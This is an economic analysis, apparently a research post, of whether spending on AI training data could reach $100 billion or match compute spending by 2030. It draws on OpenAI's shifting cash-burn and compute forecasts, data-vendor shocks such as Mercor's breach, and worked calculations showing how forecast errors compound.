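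Developers would still have reasons to buy data. A model has to be fairly competent before a hospital will let it practise on real cases. And if every customer keeps what its model learns private, thousands of models must learn the same things separately. A developer can instead buy a dataset once and use it for all of them. Purchased data would then mostly cover what many workplaces have in common, and models would learn the specifics of each workplace after deployment.

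Simulation can produce new knowledge only where somebody already understands the rules. Go is the ideal case because its rules describe the game completely. A model can learn which buttons to press from a copy of a hospital's software, but the copy will include the rule about the pharmacy only if someone who knows that rule adds it, and paying that person is spending on data. Another commenter on DePue's post proposes simulating physical and biological systems to generate measurements, but warns that this fails for something as poorly understood as the inside of a cell.

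DePue thinks models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had equally good data. He thinks physical work is about three years behind. The reasons for the data shortage differ by field. Hospitals hold vast numbers of medical records, so the main obstacle is getting permission to use them. For robotics, the web has plenty of video but few records of how hard a hand gripped or which way a joint turned. Developers can simulate some of this data because the physics of solid objects is well understood, but they must record the rest with real machines. In cell biology, many of the measurements have never been taken, so money would have to go to laboratories. Forecasts based on data vendors' revenue leave out that spending.

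### Why better methods could raise or lower spending

If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model on half as many tasks, the developer might buy half as many, or it might buy more because each task is now better value. An Epoch AI essay makes the second argument about compute. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance by about threefold a year, yet developers' spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold. According to the essay, this is because more efficient training makes the largest runs more rewarding, and because cheaper AI has more uses, especially where it can replace human labour.

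This rebound is not a general law. As Epoch AI points out, more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money. The difference lies in the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. (This is not the same as the elasticity of substitution.)

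Suppose a developer buys 1 million tasks a year at $1,000 each, and a new method doubles how much a model learns from each task. The training that one task used to provide now costs $500. If the elasticity of demand is *ε*, the developer will buy 2^*ε* times as much training as before, and its spending will change by a factor of 2^(*ε* − 1).

| Demand for data | Training wanted, in old tasks | Tasks bought | Data spending |
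|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1 million | 1 million | $1 billion |
| Elastic (ε = 1.5) | 2.83 million | 1.41 million | $1.41 billion |
| Inelastic (ε = 0.5) | 1.41 million | 0.71 million | $0.71 billion |

Data spending rises by 41% if demand is elastic and falls by 29% if it is inelastic. But the ratio of data spending to compute spending could fall in both cases. If the elasticity of substitution is about 0.5, as estimated earlier, doubling the value of each task lowers that ratio by about 30%. Data spending could then rise by 41% only if compute spending doubled. Such a rise would make DePue's forecast of $100 billion more likely to come true, but parity with compute less likely.

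The conditions for a rebound hold less clearly for data than for compute. For a rebound to occur, a data-saving method has to help the largest models, but Qin and colleagues' results suggest that some of these methods help small models most. Such methods would let smaller developers catch up cheaply without giving the biggest buyers a reason to buy more data.

Demand also has to keep growing as data gets cheaper. It may not grow within a single field, since one person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A method that reaches that rate with fewer tasks only saves money, unless harder tasks in the same field are worth buying. Demand could respond much more strongly to price across fields. If cheaper training made it profitable to automate insurance claims or building inspections, developers would start buying data they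 had ignored. DePue's view that each job needs its own data therefore supports a rebound, provided that the new method also works in those fields.

Finally, vendors have to be able to meet the extra demand. Developers can order more chips, sometimes at a high price for quick delivery, but environment vendors already struggle to produce enough good tasks. If developers want more tasks than they can get, a more efficient method would first make up for the shortage and leave spending unchanged.

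Compute spending rose while algorithms improved, but partly because investors provided more money and companies found more customers. Data spending rose over the same years for some of the same reasons, so we can't tell from its growth how much developers would have spent on data if their methods had stayed the same.

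## How earlier spending forecasts fared and how errors compound

A forecast of data spending in 2030 multiplies an estimate of current spending by several years of growth. Almost all such forecasts are too recent to compare with results. OpenAI's is a partial exception, because within about a year the company went from planning a fall in data costs to planning an eightfold rise. OpenAI has also forecast its cash flow and compute spending several times since early 2025, and the revisions give some idea of how much such estimates can change.

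### OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's payments exceed its receipts. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* compares three sets of internal forecasts that The Information reported. The last column below comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), published in December. Figures are in billions of dollars, and negative numbers are outflows.

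| Year | Forecast in Q1 2025 | Forecast in Q3 2025 | Forecast in Q1 2026 | Forecast in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | – |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | – |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | – |
| Sum, 2026 to 2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 | – |

OpenAI's expected outflow for 2028 grew almost eightfold in a year. Its forecast for the full five years went from a small surplus to a shortfall of $179 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives two later figures for the same period, about $305 billion in May 2026 and $278 billion in July. Both are for free cash flow, which OpenAI may define a little differently from cash burn.

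The forecast for 2030 hardly changed, with OpenAI running a surplus of about $40 billion in all three versions, however large the losses in earlier years. The 2030 figure may be closer to a goal than a prediction, in which case its stability doesn't show that it is reliable.

Cash burn makes OpenAI's spending forecasts look less accurate than they were, because it is the difference between two large numbers, payments and revenue. Adding revenue to burn gives a rough total for payments. In early 2026, the company expected $30 billion of revenue and $25 billion of burn that year, or about $55 billion of payments. It now expects about $35 billion of revenue and $45 billion of burn, or about $80 billion of payments, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). Expected burn rose by 80%, but expected payments rose by only about 45%.

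OpenAI's implied payments for 2027 rose from $119 billion to $145 billion, even though its expected cash burn fell from $57 billion to $40 billion. Expected burn fell because the revenue forecast for that year rose by more than the payments did, from $62 billion to $105 billion.

### Compute plans between $600 billion and $1.4 trillion

A forecast of the data-to-compute ratio also needs a figure for compute, and OpenAI's has changed just as often.

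| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $150 billion | Computing costs, 2025 to 2030 |
| Before February 2026 | Over $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure commitments "in the coming years" |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Planned spending by 2030 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $665 billion | Training and running models through 2030 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Compute spending by 2030 |
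| July 2026 | $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The fall from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, which Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, is probably not a cut of more than half, because the first figure covers commitments with no stated end date and the second covers payments by 2030. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site, describes an eight-year, $138 billion contract with Amazon. If OpenAI began paying in 2026 and paid the same amount each year, it would pay about $52 billion of that after 2030. OpenAI has also committed $250 billion to Microsoft without saying when it will spend the money.

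Stan calculates that the $856 billion in a July presentation is 43% more than the $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February, but warns that "compute" and "compute and infrastructure" may be different categories. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes a 25% rise in what appears to be a single measure. The $856 billion is another 14% above the $750 billion, although both figures date from July. So a little over half of the 43% seems to be a real increase, and the rest seems to come from a difference in definition.

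The September 2025 figure is harder to reconcile with the others. *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) reports that OpenAI expected computing costs of more than $150 billion from 2025 through 2030. The July 2026 total is more than five times as much, for a period one year shorter. Some of the gap must come from differences in scope, but nobody outside the company can say how much. The article's headline also uses "spending" for the $115 billion, which is cash burn. The yearly outflows in the Q3 2025 forecast add up to almost exactly that amount.

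Cumulative totals can also be mistaken for annual ones. The Chinese headline about the $750 billion can easily be read as spending in 2030 alone, but the article says *by* 2030. Anyone who took it for a single year would use a compute figure five times the annual average for 2026 to 2030, and get a ratio of data spending to compute spending that is five times too low.

OpenAI's plans for training have changed too. It had projected about $19 billion of R&D compute for 2026, but The Decoder reports a later plan to spend $32 billion on training models that year and about $65 billion in 2027. If OpenAI's data plan stayed the same, the 2026 ratio of data to compute spending would fall from 0.08 to 0.05. The later plan puts training at nearly $440 billion through 2030, about two thirds of the $665 billion total. That leaves roughly $110 billion a year for 2028 to 2030.

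OpenAI may not be able to spend that much. 鲍 (2026) reports in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* that the July presentation put the company's revenue from 2026 to 2030 at about $840 billion. That is less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute and infrastructure alone, so the plan depends on outside money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but by December it was still trying to close a $20 billion round. Suppliers may also fall short. Nvidia's chief executive has said that current supply meets only about 70% of demand.

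If compute spending came in below plan, the ratio of data spending to compute spending could rise even if developers bought no more data. But it might not rise, because a company short of money would probably cut its data budget too.

### Sudden changes in a market with few buyers

A few developers buy most training data, so one developer's decision affects total spending much more than it would in a market with thousands of customers. Model makers provide 91% of Mercor's revenue. If five of them accounted for equal shares of that, losing one would cost Mercor 18% of its revenue, or about $110 million every six months at the level of early 2026.

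Scale AI lost customers after Meta invested in it in June 2025, for a reason that had little to do with the quality of its data. By September, it had lost key contracts with Google and OpenAI, according to Çelebi (2025) in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*. Scale had reportedly expected revenue of $2 billion that year. A forecaster who extrapolated Scale's growth would have missed the loss, and one who later extrapolated its competitors' growth would have counted some orders that had moved from Scale as new demand.

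On March 27, 2026, hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor confirmed to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was among the thousands of companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that about four terabytes of data were stolen. The data included the personal details of more than 40,000 people and may have included the criteria that several developers use to select and label their data.

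Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April. OpenAI investigated the breach but kept its projects going. In late July, 茄子 reported that Meta had still not resumed.

Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, although a forecaster would reasonably have lowered the estimate for the company that April. In November, Mercor raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. We can't tell whether Meta had been a small customer or other customers increased their orders by more than Meta had been spending, because the size of Meta's contract is not public.

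The effect on total data spending depends on who did the work for Meta instead. If Meta gave the work to other vendors, the combined revenue of all vendors would be unchanged. If it used its own staff, vendor revenue would fall by the full value of the contract, but total data spending would fall by less.

Çelebi reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all build some of their own RL environments. In April 2026, Meta also began recording its employees' activity at work to get AI training data, in a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. It paused the programme in June after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Within about three months, Meta had suspended work with an outside vendor and paused data collection from its own staff. Recording people doing their normal jobs costs little, so neither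 starting nor pausing the programme would have changed Meta's data spending much, however useful the data was.

### How the errors multiply

If data spending is *B* today and grows by a factor *g* each year, it will be *B* × *g*^4 in four years. DePue's $7 billion, doubling every year from 2026, becomes $112 billion in 2030.

Neither input is known that precisely. Estimates of current spending run from about $5 billion to well over $10 billion, so a range of $5 billion to $15 billion is reasonable. For growth, market researchers expect a factor of about 1.3 a year, OpenAI's data plan implies 1.5, and Mercor's projection for its whole business needs about 2.5. A range of 1.2 to 2.5 covers all of these. The two extreme results are:

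$5 billion × 1.2^4 = $10 billion

$15 billion × 2.5^4 = $586 billion

The higher result is 57 times the lower. Uncertainty about current spending accounts for a factor of 3, and uncertainty about growth for a factor of 19. In a one-year forecast, however, uncertainty about growth contributes a factor of only 2.1, less than uncertainty about current spending does. Growth becomes the larger source of error when the forecast looks more than about 18 months ahead.

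Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently and each is spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling within the range is equally likely, 80% of results fall between $23 billion and about $260 billion, and around 40% are above $100 billion. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not real-world probabilities, but they show that a forecast of $100 billion is well inside the range and far from certain.

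Estimating the ratio also requires a range for compute spending. It seems plausible that the five largest developers will together spend $200 billion to $1 trillion on R&D compute in 2030. The low end averages $40 billion per developer, a little more than OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026. The high end averages $200 billion per developer, nearly twice the yearly average OpenAI's plan implies for 2028 to 2030.

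In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, which are $8.7 billion for current data spending, 1.73-fold for annual growth, and $447 billion for compute spending.

| Input changed | Values | Data spending in 2030 | Data-to-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $78 billion | 0.17 |
| Current data spending | $5 billion to $15 billion | $45 billion to $135 billion | 0.10 to 0.30 |
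| Yearly growth of data spending | 1.2 to 2.5 | $18 billion to $338 billion | 0.04 to 0.76 |
| R&D compute spending in 2030 | $1 trillion to $200 billion | $78 billion | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| All three | As above | $10 billion to $586 billion | 0.01 to 2.9 |

Growth in data spending is again the largest source of uncertainty, and compute spending is now the second largest. Even if data spending were exactly $112 billion, the ratio of data spending to compute spending could range from 0.11 to 0.56. On the same assumptions as before, 80% of the combinations give a ratio between about 0.05 and 0.7, and only about 4% give a ratio of 1 or more. To match the middle figure for compute, data spending would have to grow 2.8-fold a year from $7 billion, which is above the top of its growth range.

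The assumption that the inputs vary independently is wrong in at least one way. The same investors pay for both data and chips, so a funding boom or collapse would move spending on both in the same direction. That makes very high and very low ratios less likely than the table suggests, but it doesn't narrow the range for data spending in dollars.

An error in the latest spending figure compounds when forecasters also use that figure to calculate growth, as they often do. Suppose developers spent $3.5 billion last year and $7 billion this year, but a forecaster mistakes a high run rate for a full year's revenue and puts this year at $10.5 billion. Growth then looks threefold instead of twofold, and the forecast for four years ahead is $851 billion instead of $112 billion. The 50% error grows to more than sevenfold because the wrong figure enters the calculation once as the base and four more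 times through the growth rate. Measuring growth over three years instead of one would reduce the overestimate to about 2.6-fold.

Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found estimates of Anthropic's 2024 revenue that ranged from $200 million to $1 billion, which put its yearly growth between 2.6-fold and 11.5-fold. They also note that xAI's projection of its 2025 revenue rose from $100 million in February of that year to $1 billion by June.

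The starting date also matters. If $7 billion doubles each year for three and a half years instead of four, it reaches only $79 billion.

### How long a trend can last

Heninger and Kidd's work also provides a test of simple extrapolation. In 2025 they estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year and would reach $12.7 billion that year. Continuing the trend gives $41 billion for 2026 and $130 billion for 2027. OpenAI now expects about $35 billion and $105 billion. In 2025 it forecast only $55 billion to $60 billion for 2027, so the trend has been the better guide so far.

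Over longer periods, the same method gives impossible results. Heninger and Kidd extended the growth in the capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised, and found that the three companies would have received $864 trillion by July 2033, more than the world's total wealth of about $500 trillion. Extending the trend in employee numbers, they found that Anthropic would have hired 600 billion people by 2047. They did these calculations to show that growth must slow at some point, but the trend can't be used to predict when.

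Data spending is still far from any such limit. At $7 billion and doubling every year, it would not pass the current output of the world economy until 2040. There are more specific reasons to doubt the trend before 2030, such as the chance that AI might replace the people who produce the data.

### If AI replaces the experts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

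Automated AI researchers might find training methods that need less purchased data, or build RL environments that currently take engineers a week each. Data spending could then fall or rise, depending on how strongly demand responds to cheaper training. AI that beat top experts at their own work would affect spending more directly, because developers would have much less reason to pay a lawyer $400 an hour to write tasks and check answers.

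A single growth rate cannot describe data spending that depends on whether experts are still needed. Suppose spending reaches $112 billion in 2030 if they are still needed, and falls to $10 billion if they are replaced. With a 35% chance of replacement, the average forecast is $76 billion, and with a 65% chance it is $46 billion. Neither average is close to either outcome. Giving both amounts and the chance of each would be more informative.

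The second amount could be far too low. Even the most expert model would lack knowledge that nobody has recorded, and hospitals could still charge for access to their records. Developers might also want people to check the most important data for some time after models became better at producing it. And spending could rise quickly just before the fall, as developers competed to finish training in the remaining fields.

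More sceptical forecasts put these events well after 2030. Heninger and Kidd cite the forecasting site Metaculus, which then expected general AI in July 2033, and a 2023 survey that gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. Both forecasts predate the AI Futures Project's update, and the survey is especially dated because it came before most of the recent progress. Heninger and Kidd also have a separate reason for doubt. They think developers could plausibly run into serious economic limits before 2033, because the money available to them cannot keep growing at its current rate.

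Slower AI progress would not necessarily increase data spending. If progress slowed because investors stopped providing money, developers would still need experts in 2030 but would have less to pay them with. The $100 billion forecast is most likely to be right if AI earns enough to fund large data budgets but still cannot do the experts' work.

Replacing human-produced data with model-generated data would also lower the ratio of data spending to compute spending, because it would reduce the first and increase the second. Suppose data spending is $112 billion and R&D compute spending is $447 billion, a ratio of 0.25. If developers moved $50 billion from experts to chips that generate data, data spending would fall to $62 billion, compute spending would rise to $497 billion, and the ratio would halve to 0.12, with total spending unchanged.
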